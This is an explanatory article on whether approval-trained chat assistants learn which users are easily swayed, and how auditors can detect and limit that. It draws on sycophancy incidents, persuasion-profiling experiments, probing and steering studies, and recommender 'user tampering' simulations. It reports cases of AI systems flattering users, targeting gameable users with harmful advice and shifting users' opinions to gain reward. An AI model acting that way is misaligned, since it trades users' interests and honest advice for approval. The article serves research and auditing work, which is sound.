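# Do conversational assistants learn which users are easily swayed? How to detect and limit models of user susceptibility

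## What a susceptibility model is and what would count as finding one

A susceptibility model is a conversational assistant's internal estimate of which ways of wording a reply will win over the person it is talking to. Companies train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on signs of approval, and people differ in what wins their approval. Training could therefore teach an assistant to tell easily swayed users from the rest and to treat them differently.

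Suppose two people with identical finances ask an assistant whether to put their savings into opening a café. One says she has compared three leases and wants to know what she has missed. The other says he trusts the assistant more than his friends, who keep discouraging him. The assistant starts by telling her how many new cafés close and how small her cash reserve is. When it answers him, it starts by praising his courage and mentions his cash reserve in the last line or not at all.

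*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of replies much like these. The same trained model answered two users who differed only in their character traits, and behaved harmfully with just one. Both users were simulated, and the training deliberately included users who reward bad advice. Someone auditing a real assistant needs to work out whether ordinary training on approval has a similar effect, and how to tell.

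A *user model* is whatever an assistant internally represents about the person it is talking to, whether or not it mentions it. Assistants often act on such information without saying so. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, gave 24 AI models identical tasks under different user identities. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, 22 of the 24 reported less confidence in their own behaviour than they did to an unknown person, yet the newest GPT and Claude models almost never mentioned the user in their written reasoning. A *framing* is the way a reply is presented (flattering, fearful, authoritative, candid), as distinct from the facts it states. A *susceptibility model* is a user model that predicts which framings will win this user's approval, agreement or continued use.

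### How approval becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to continue text from a huge body of human writing. Developers then turn it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number called the *reward*, and training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training this way and lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, and whether users like the answer as parts of the score.

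*Feedback training* means reinforcement learning whose reward comes from users' reactions, such as ratings, satisfaction or continued use. It is used in deployed products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please users. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

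*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a separate model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply, then used that prediction as one of three rewards. When Meta gave this reward the heaviest weight it tried, hearts rose 28% in live tests. The design is relevant to susceptibility because the predictor reads up to ten turns of the preceding conversation along with the reply, so it can score the same reply higher after one person's messages than after another's. Such a reward can carry information about which users like which replies, even if nobody intended it to.

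Ratings from paid annotators mostly lack this property. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. When users rate their own conversations, the messages they wrote give the model information about them.

None of this establishes that any company's assistant tells users apart. The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that user approval can make a deployed model more flattering, but an assistant can flatter everybody without a susceptibility model.

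### The quantity to predict

Take a user *u* and two framings of the same content, *a* and *b*. Define

g(u) = E[feedback | u, a] − E[feedback | u, b]

where E stands for the average over many occasions. If *a* is flattery and *b* is candour, g(u) measures how much more approval flattery earns from this person than candour does. It is positive for someone who rewards flattery and negative for someone who resents it. A susceptibility model is any internal state of the assistant that predicts g(u).

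This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe g(u) directly for a single reply, where the user sees only one of the two framings. An auditor has to estimate it, either by randomly varying the framing over many replies to the same person or by comparing groups of similar people. The definition is also broad enough to include an internal estimate of a user's age, or of how upset he is, if that estimate happens to predict his reaction to flattery. The existence of such a state is therefore weak grounds for alarm, and an auditor mostly needs to find out what the assistant does with it.

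Much of what it does may be harmless. An assistant that uses shorter words with a child is choosing a framing that suits its user, and the child may well rate it higher for that. The child still gets the same facts, whereas the café owner got fewer. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) calls adjustments of length, formality or technicality *preference personalisation* and distinguishes them from *value personalisation*, where the model adapts to its user's ideology or values.

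An assistant could also use an estimate of susceptibility to protect the user. Someone in a crisis may be unusually easy to sway, and an assistant that detects this ought to take more care over what it encourages. The same internal estimate could serve flattery in another conversation. The two uses differ in whether the estimate shifts the reply towards the user's interests or towards winning the user's approval at the expense of those interests.

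No formula for g(u) can settle that, because g(u) measures only approval. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four considerations that definitions of manipulation draw on: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it acts on that incentive systematically (which the paper calls intent, without implying a mind), whether the person is unaware of the influence, and whether the influence does harm. A positive g(u) establishes only the incentive. Harm needs its own standard, and some cases will be disputed, such as when an assistant comforts a bereaved user today and leaves the awkward facts about the will for next week.

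Williams and colleagues include harm in the definitions of both their terms. They call a user *gameable* if an assistant can use harmful means to get positive feedback from them. *Targeting* means treating gameable users in a harmful way while behaving properly with everyone else.

### When telling users apart pays

Whether feedback training rewards targeting depends on how many gameable users there are and how well the assistant can recognise them. A small example with invented numbers makes the dependence visible. Let the reward run from 0 to 1, and let the average rewards be these:

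| | Candour | Flattery | g(u), flattery minus candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Gameable user | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 |

Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Candour to everyone yields 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.692. Flattery to everyone yields 0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.410. Perfect targeting, with candour for the 98% and flattery for the 2%, yields 0.686 + 0.018 = 0.704.

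So the harmful policy gets the highest reward, though by a margin of only 0.012. Flattering everyone does worse than being candid with everyone in this population, and would do better only if more than a third of users were gameable. If *p* is the share of gameable users, candour to all gets 0.7 − 0.4*p* and flattery to all gets 0.4 + 0.5*p*, which are equal at *p* = 1/3.

Real recognition is imperfect. Let the assistant spot gameable users at rate *s* and mistake ordinary users for gameable ones at rate *f*, and let it flatter everyone it flags. Compared with candour to all, it gains 0.02 × 0.6 × s = 0.012s from the gameable users it catches and loses 0.98 × 0.3 × f = 0.294f on the ordinary users it misjudges. Targeting pays only when

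0.012s > 0.294f

which means that *s* must be more than 24.5 times *f*. An assistant that catches 90% of gameable users can afford to misjudge fewer than 3.7% of the ordinary ones. At a 5% error rate it would earn more by being candid with everybody.

The one-third threshold also applies to individual users, so flattering one is worthwhile only if the chance that they are gameable exceeds one in three. A rare group is worth targeting only if the assistant can recognise its members accurately. If 2% of users are gameable, the conversation must provide enough evidence to raise that chance to more than one in three, and the factor of 24.5 measures how much evidence that takes. If a quarter of users are gameable, the factor drops to 1.5.

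A user's first message is often weak evidence of their goal. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Guesses about a user's goal based on the opening message had a balanced accuracy (the success rate averaged over the groups) of 0.63. If an assistant acted on guesses that caught 63% of gameable users and misjudged 37% of ordinary ones, its average reward in the 2% population above would fall from 0.692 to 0.591.

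An assistant should be able to estimate a user's susceptibility better after longer interaction. MIT LIDS's news article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that models mirrored their users more only if the models could accurately infer the users' beliefs from the conversation. Stored memories of past conversations also provide cues. OpenAI saw user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

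Training can find the margin of 0.012, small as it is, because that figure is an average over all users and reinforcement learning updates a model on particular conversations. In a conversation with a gameable user, the flattering reply beats the candid one by 0.6, twice the difference that favours candour with an ordinary user. If the cues are clear, training can push the model toward flattery with gameable users and toward candour with the rest, without much interference between the two. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, targeting emerged when only 2% of users were gameable.

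However, Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may fail to pursue an incentive it has, because it saw too little data, trained too briefly, lacked the capacity or settled on a worse strategy that was good enough. An auditor can use arithmetic like the above to decide where to look, but still has to examine the system itself.

### Encoded, used, produced by training

"The assistant has learned which users are easily swayed" combines three claims: the model encodes this information, the model uses it in choosing a reply, and feedback training produced or strengthened it. Each could be true without the next, and each requires different evidence.

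To look for encoding, researchers examine a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports that several openly available chatbots contain an interpretable user model, in which inferences about the user correspond to particular directions in the activations. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to susceptibility in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They prompted models to state their assumptions about people asking for personal advice or a verdict on their own conduct, and "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. Probes could predict scores for that assumption and related ones from the activations.

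A user's supposed wish for validation is a plausible proxy for g(u), but it is a different quantity, since someone may want validation and still rate an honest answer higher. A probe may also succeed by detecting the wording of a message rather than any estimate the model has made of the user. The café owner says outright that his friends discourage him, and the activations of a model that has read this will reflect it.

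Showing that an assistant uses its model of a user requires an intervention. *Steering* means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction, while keeping the prompt the same, to see whether its output changes. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered a small open model's estimate of whether its user meant harm. Steering the estimate towards "benign" cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, while steering along the direction for the user's gender had little more effect than steering along a random one. This is evidence that the model used its estimate of the user protectively, and a claim about flattery would need the same kind of evidence.

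Removing a signal is the complementary test. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) found that deleting the internal trace of a demographic cue could suppress the cue's influence on recommendations. This was often more effective than a written instruction to ignore demographics.

Being able to read a user's attributes from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses them. Holmov and colleagues compared a model's raw activations with a compressed version that they had trained for steering as well as reading. Probes read the user's attributes from the two about equally well, but steering changed the model's answers about its user 21% of the time with the raw activations and 78% with the compressed version. A direction that is good for reading an estimate may therefore be poor for changing behaviour. Successful steering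 also doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended assumption. Cheng and colleagues could raise and lower sycophancy by steering along their probes, but they warn that the directions may capture features of language that only accompany the assumption.

The claim about origin is the hardest of the three to establish, because there is a good rival explanation. People often want validation from each other, and models learn from human writing. On this account, a model would assume that users want validation even if it were never trained on thumbs-up ratings from users. Cheng and colleagues showed people posts from a Reddit forum where the writers ask whether they were in the wrong. When the question was for other humans, 68% of responses named reassurance or emotional support as what the asker wanted, compared with 54% when participants imagined putting it to an AI.

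Deciding between the explanations requires comparing the same model before and after feedback training, and comparing both with a training run in which no user rewards flattery. Zhang and colleagues did the behavioural half of this comparison. They trained one model repeatedly on simulated users, varying only the share who wanted validation, from none to half. With none, the model sided with people who were at fault about as often as it had before training. It did so more often as the share rose, so the approval of users who wanted validation caused the increase. The model could not see what each user wanted, and it became readier to endorse all of them, including those who had asked to be told if they were wrong. This is called a *threshold shift*. In this study, feedback training produced flattery that did not depend on a susceptibility model.

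## How much people differ in what persuades them

A susceptibility model helps an assistant only if g(u), the extra approval one framing gets over another, differs from user to user. The differences also have to last, or past reactions will not predict future ones. Marketing researchers were measuring such differences ten years before ChatGPT, and they found larger ones than most later work with language models suggests.

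### Persuasion profiles

Psychologists sort persuasive messages into *influence strategies*. For example, authority messages cite experts, consensus messages cite what other people do, and scarcity messages cite limited supply. Any of these strategies can accompany the same request, so they are framings in the sense used here. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, examined whether different strategies work on different people. They asked 179 students to rate science fiction novels, most of which were shown with a persuasive reason for their selection, such as "Over a million copies sold!" They could then estimate a strategy's effect on each student by comparing that student's ratings with and without it.

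Authority and consensus both raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41.3% of the students and significantly so for 12.8%. Kaptein and Eckles expect the 41.3% figure to be too high, because the individual estimates were noisy and a passing mood could look like a personal trait. General gullibility did not explain the pattern, since some students who reacted badly to authority reacted well to consensus.

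In a second experiment, 70 students rated books in three weekly sessions, and the differences between them persisted. Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of the variation. Records of how people had reacted captured differences that the questionnaires missed.

What such differences are worth to a persuader depends on how many people a strategy puts off. Suppose its effect follows a bell curve across people, with a positive average *m* and a standard deviation *s*. A persuader who knows nothing about individuals uses the strategy on everyone and gains *m* per person. One who knows each person's reaction uses it only where it helps, and gains

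E[max(g, 0)] = m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative probability and φ the height of the standard normal curve. If 41.3% of people react negatively, this comes to 2.4*m*, so knowing people more than doubles the gain. If 12.8% do, it comes to 1.06*m*, and the knowledge is hardly worth having. The experiment is compatible with either.

A *persuasion profile* is a record of which strategies have worked on one person. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, built a system that kept such profiles for customers of a commercial fitness service. The customers wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Anyone who had not uploaded for three days got an email reminder, and another after six days. The system either sent the plain reminder or added a line based on authority, consensus or scarcity.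 It counted an email as a success if the customer uploaded within 24 hours of opening it.

For each customer and strategy, the system estimated the chance of success as

(k + Mμ) / (n + M)

Here *n* is the number of emails that used the strategy, *k* is how many of them succeeded, μ is the starting estimate, and *M* is the number of emails the starting estimate counts for. Kaptein and van Halteren set μ to 0.52 for authority, 0.50 for consensus, 0.47 for scarcity and 0.39 for the plain reminder. They gave these estimates little weight, with *M* at only about 1.5.

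Suppose a new customer opens an authority email and does not upload. The authority estimate for her drops from 0.52 to (0 + 1.5 × 0.52) / (1 + 1.5) = 0.31, which is below the estimate for the plain reminder. Next she gets a consensus email and uploads the same evening. Her consensus estimate rises from 0.50 to (1 + 1.5 × 0.50) / (1 + 1.5) = 0.70. After two emails, the gap between the two estimates has grown from 0.02 to 0.39.

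Two emails are also little evidence, since she may have been away from her computer the first time. The system therefore drew a random value from the plausible range for each strategy and used the strategy with the highest draw. This let it sometimes try strategies whose effects were still uncertain, even when another strategy had a higher estimate.

Kaptein and van Halteren randomly assigned 1,129 customers to receive adaptive messages, randomly chosen messages, plain reminders, or the authority messages that had scored best in a pretest. Reminders became less effective as customers received more of them. This decline was slower with adaptive messages than with plain reminders or the pretested messages, but not significantly slower than with random ones (p = 0.13), so variety may account for much of the benefit. Over the whole trial, plain reminders had the highest success rate, at 28.5%,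 compared with 26.3% for adaptive messages and 25.6% for random ones.

Kaptein (2011), in *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, reported higher revenue for a shopping system that used profiles. Kaptein and Duplinsky (2013), in *Combining multiple influence strategies to increase consumer compliance*, found that combining strategies did not increase compliance, and that in an online advertising campaign a single strategy did better than several together. Sellers therefore have something to gain from choosing the right strategy, and can't avoid the trouble of profiling by using every strategy at once.

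### Tailoring by language models

The case for tailoring messages to personality was well known from a Facebook experiment that Matz and colleagues published in 2017. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that the experiment involved more than 3.5 million people, focused on extraversion and openness to experience, and found that tailored advertisements changed what people bought. A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a short list. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write the messages. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, messages matched to the recipient's psychological profile were significantly more influential than messages without personalisation.

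The best-known result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

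The odds of winning greater agreement were 81.2% higher for GPT-4 with this information than for a human without it (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This overstates the information's effect because it also includes any difference between GPT-4 and a human debater. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% above the same human baseline, which could be due to chance. The information therefore multiplied GPT-4's odds by about 1.5 (1.812/1.219), and the evidence for this smaller effect is not strong (p = 0.04). Human debaters who received the same information did no better than those without it.

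Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. They gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about a participant and had it write that person a single message on one of four policy issues. Other participants read a message tailored to the wrong attributes, or the best generic message GPT-4 could write. Compared with a control group, correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, wrongly tailored ones by 3.12, and the generic message by 6.20.

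Correctly tailored messages did not differ statistically significantly from the generic message. The p-value of 0.226 implies a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.9 points, so tailoring might have helped, but probably by less than one point. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no detectable difference either.

A far larger experiment that Hackenburg and other colleagues published in 2025 supports the same conclusion. It covered 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade, and prompting it well, increased its persuasiveness more than personalisation or model size did.

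*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) also found that training mattered. In an experiment with 835 people, GPT-4 texts personalised to each reader's profile changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. Training a small model on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Every model-written text was personalised, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of tailoring, but it shows that access to a profile does not guarantee persuasion.

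Pooling the literature has not yet settled the disagreement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (a standardised difference of 0.02), though results varied widely between studies. Only one of the twelve estimates involved personalisation, and it came from the debates by Salvi and colleagues.

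### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is what the persuader knows about each person. Age, education and party only roughly predict an individual's views, and Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that GPT-4 makes the predictions worse by treating everyone in a group as holding its most common view. A message aimed at "a Democrat" may then put off many actual Democrats. The persuasion profiles used each person's own past reactions, which avoids guessing from group membership.

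The format probably matters too. A debater, like a conversational assistant, sees which arguments the other person raises and can answer them. By the second round of the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 therefore had much more information about its opponent than six demographic facts. The writer of a static message gets no such information from the reader. Dalmiere and colleagues chose ten topics on which opinions had moved most in those debates, but GPT-4's personalised texts had no effect on opinions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments differ in other ways.

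Tailored messages also have to beat generic ones, and GPT-4's generic messages were good. On sanctions against China, the generic message moved opinion by 11.94 points and the tailored ones by 7.29. Fitting the argument to the reader's attributes may have displaced a better argument. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements by language models with advertisements by human experts and also found that the models were good at general appeals. When both were written for a particular personality, participants preferred the model's advertisements 51.1% of the time, which is a tie. When both used general appeals such as authority or consensus, participants preferred the model's 59.1% of the time.

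The studies measure different outcomes, and the size of a shift in one is a poor guide to the size of a shift in another. Kaptein and Eckles recorded how much people liked a novel they had just heard of, and the Facebook experiment recorded purchases. Hackenburg and Margetts tried to shift views on NATO and renewable energy. People already had opinions on both topics, and on renewable energy most already agreed.

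### Predictions from history and from the body

If past behaviour is the better guide, a model should be able to predict what will persuade someone from their earlier writing. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to comments that change their mind. The system searched the poster's earlier posts and comments for relevant material and summarised it in a short profile. A language model then used the profile to predict whether a given comment would change the poster's mind.

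With Llama-3.3-70B as the predictor, the profile raised the F1 score from 33% to 47%. F1 combines the share of successful comments the model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The improvement looks much smaller on a measure that does not depend on the cutoff for a positive prediction. The probability that the model ranked a successful comment above an unsuccessful one rose from 0.654 to 0.683, where 0.5 is guessing. With GPT-4o-mini, this probability fell slightly, from 0.642 to 0.630.

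So most of these models' predictive power came from the post and the comment, and the person's history added little. Park and colleagues also found that the useful parts of a history changed with the topic and with the predictor. This is evidence against a single trait of being easily swayed, and it is consistent with the finding that students resisted authority but followed the crowd.

An assistant might also adapt to how a person is reacting in the moment. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot received these measurements in some conversations, and for the first half of the session participants didn't know that it could.

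While the sensing was hidden, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across the whole session, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its position with the signals than without them (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). This is a large effect from a very small sample. It is also unclear whether the signals were responsible, because the chatbot received them together with an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and had neither when sensing was off. A control condition that kept the instruction but used someone else's heartbeat would have separated the two.

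Telling people about tailoring may not protect them much. After Wei and colleagues disclosed the sensing, its effect on ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but they found no clear evidence that its effect on opinions had changed. The disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or familiarity could explain the change in ratings. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements in three studies and found that advertisements tailored to personality kept their advantage.

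### How large a difference an auditor should expect

An auditor should expect demographic tailoring to add little to a single message's effect on beliefs, perhaps a percentage point or nothing. The effect of tailoring could be larger in conversation. The debates run by Salvi and colleagues are the best evidence that it is, but their estimate is too imprecise to base plans on.

Small differences are much easier for a company to train on than for an outsider to detect. In the fitness trial, the gap between adaptive and random reminders was 0.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, an experimenter would need about 61,000 reminders in each group, even if the reminders were all independent. The trial had roughly 2,600 per group. A company that collects millions of ratings has enough data for such a gap to influence training, but an auditor who reviews a few hundred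 conversations would almost certainly miss it.

Approval may vary between people more than belief change does. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a body of research in which political messages affect people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways. If that is right, the best argument for one person is usually a good argument for another, and a persuader has little reason to distinguish between them. Approval depends more on what each person wants from the conversation, so g(u) can easily be positive for one user and negative for another.

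The evidence for this is indirect. Kaptein and Eckles found large differences in ratings, which are a form of approval, but opinions about an unfamiliar novel are also easier to change than opinions about NATO. Wei and colleagues measured both ratings and beliefs, but had too few participants to compare how much individuals varied in each. A proper test would require giving the same people many replies in different framings and recording, for each reply, how they rated it and whether they changed their minds.

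Until then, the weak results on political microtargeting are not a good reason to dismiss susceptibility models. Those experiments asked a model to change people's beliefs. An assistant trained on approval can often earn its reward by agreeing with people, which only requires recognising who wants agreement.

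## What recommender systems show about learning to influence users

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products a person sees next, and companies were training them on users' reactions long before they trained assistants that way. They are the nearest precedent for a susceptibility model. The assistant that flatters the café owner relies on his existing liking for flattery, but a system that serves the same person for months may also get more reward by changing what that person likes.

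### How a recommender represents a user

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the ranking system of a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For each user, the platform keeps an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that the system infers from the user's past engagement. The system combines the embedding with features of each candidate video and of the context, such as the time of day, to predict how long the user would watch and whether they would like or share the video. It then combines these predictions into a score, weighting them according to the platform's business goals, and sends the user the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores.

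In the simplest version, the system represents the user and the video as lists of numbers of equal length. It multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the first entry stands for cooking and the second for politics, though the entries of a real embedding have no such labels. For a user at (0.8, 0.3), a pure cooking video scores 0.8 and a pure politics video scores 0.3. If she watches several political videos to the end, the system raises her second entry and shows her more of them.

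A recommender's embedding of a user is a model of that user. It is close to a susceptibility model because it predicts what will keep the person watching, but the recommender uses it to rank existing videos rather than to choose how to word a reply.

### Why changing the user can pay

A *myopic* recommender maximises the user's reaction to the next item, but many platforms now look further ahead. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest credits a recommendation with the saves, downloads and similar actions that follow it in the same session, giving less weight to later ones. They chose actions that predict whether people keep coming back. The method increased engagement and retention in live tests, and Pinterest now uses it in its home feed, search and notifications.

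Looking ahead is harmless if users' preferences stay fixed. If recommendations alter preferences, the system can also raise its reward by shifting users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. A preference may be easier to satisfy because more content suits it, or because people who hold it strongly click more. The Pinterest work doesn't test whether its recommendations change anyone's preferences, so evidence about such shifts comes mainly from simulations.

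### User tampering

The most detailed of these simulations is Kasirzadeh and Evans's, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023). They model recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard way to set up a reinforcement learning problem. At each step the system observes a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In their example the system recommends 30 political articles in a row. The state records how many left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles the system has shown the user, and how many of each the user has clicked. The action is the slant of the next article, and a click gives a reward of 1. A click on the thirtieth article counts about 97% as much as a click on the first.

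This description leaves out the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob saw his friends in the photos. The system's state is the same for both, yet Alice is likelier to click on an article about federal politics. They therefore add a hidden variable for whatever opinions the clicks don't reveal, and draw a causal diagram that contains two kinds of route from a recommendation to a reward:

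recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

recommendation → user's later opinions → later clicks → later reward

Designers want the system to use the first route. The second gives it an incentive to change users' opinions whenever doing so would bring more clicks, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call *user tampering*. By their definition, a *policy* (the rule by which the system picks its actions) exploits user tampering if it ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can create that world in a simulation, but not on a real platform. One proposed remedy is to use *path-specific objectives*, which exclude the second route from the reward calculation.

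The simulation had five users: strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right. The strong left user clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on others with probability 0.1, and the right-wing users mirrored the left-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans also added a rule, based on research about political polarisation and hidden from the policy. Each article a partisan user was shown from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

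A recommender could get more total clicks from the strong left user by first showing her right-wing articles. Thirty left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Now suppose that each right-wing article multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 1.082, an invented figure. Eight right-wing articles would raise that chance from 0.4 to 0.75 and get 0.8 clicks themselves. The remaining 22 articles, all left-wing, would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A myopic system would never show the first right-wing article, because doing so gives up 0.3 of a click.

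Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the policy by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much future reward each action brings in each state. With left-wing users, the policy mainly showed left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which hardened those leanings, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The hidden rule did not affect the centrist user, who got articles that suited their initial preferences. The same phases appeared with simulated users who were not included in training.

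So the policy learned to recognise from clicks which users it could change, and it treated them differently from the one it could not, which is close to targeting. But Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the experiment, and it was easy to find with only three possible actions. A cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs still converged on tampering when a safer policy would have done nearly as well.

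### Incentives that short horizons are supposed to hide

A recommender rewarded only for users' immediate reactions can still learn to influence them, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable, which it might do by changing people's interests or driving some people away. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the learning method would not act on it even with unlimited training.

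Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which cooperating loses a learner half a point now and earns it a full point at the next step. A learner that maximises only its immediate reward should never cooperate, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost never did. But when they trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, large groups of learners often cooperated. Each learner was still trained to maximise only its immediate reward, but those that had cooperated a step earlier scored better when the selection happened.

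The same selection method had a similar effect in a toy news recommender where articles changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Selection improved accuracy sooner and also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so a test on a weak model could miss it. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the game but not in the news recommender.

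A company that keeps whichever version of its product retains the most users is doing a slower form of this selection. An auditor may miss this by inspecting a reward that covers a single reply without asking how the company chose between finished models.

### Measuring and penalising preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed estimating a recommender's influence before anyone deploys it. Their method trains a model on logs of what users saw and chose, and uses it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. It then compares the result with preferences that the designers consider safe. The distance between the two is

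D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step *t*, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the safe comparison. The dot is the multiply-and-add score from the cooking example. D is large when users enjoy items they would not have enjoyed without the recommender's influence.

The paper uses two comparisons: the user's initial preferences u₀, and the preferences uₜʳⁿᵈ that the user would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for natural change. The penalised recommender maximises

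E[xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜʳⁿᵈ]

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each comparison. The experiments weighted all three terms equally. An item now earns full reward only if the user's earlier and "natural" selves would have valued it too. The total scores in simulation were:

| Items scored by | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
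| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training produced the most engagement, but the recommended items had negative value under the users' original preferences. Adding the penalty made that value positive and lowered engagement by 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree.

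These figures assume perfect knowledge of how preferences change. When the recommender was trained on the learned model of users instead, the penalty still raised the true sum, from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model overestimated the result for the unpenalised recommender in the table (8.91 instead of 6.33), but ranked the two recommenders correctly. The simulation was also designed to favour manipulation, since users with certain preferences made more predictable choices.

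Deciding which changes the penalty should allow is hard. Comparing users' preferences with their initial ones penalises a recommender for helping someone discover jazz. Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change people is different from having an incentive to keep them as they are, and often better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting both the total shift in preferences a system may cause, relative to a baseline, and the shift at each step.

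### Evidence from real platforms

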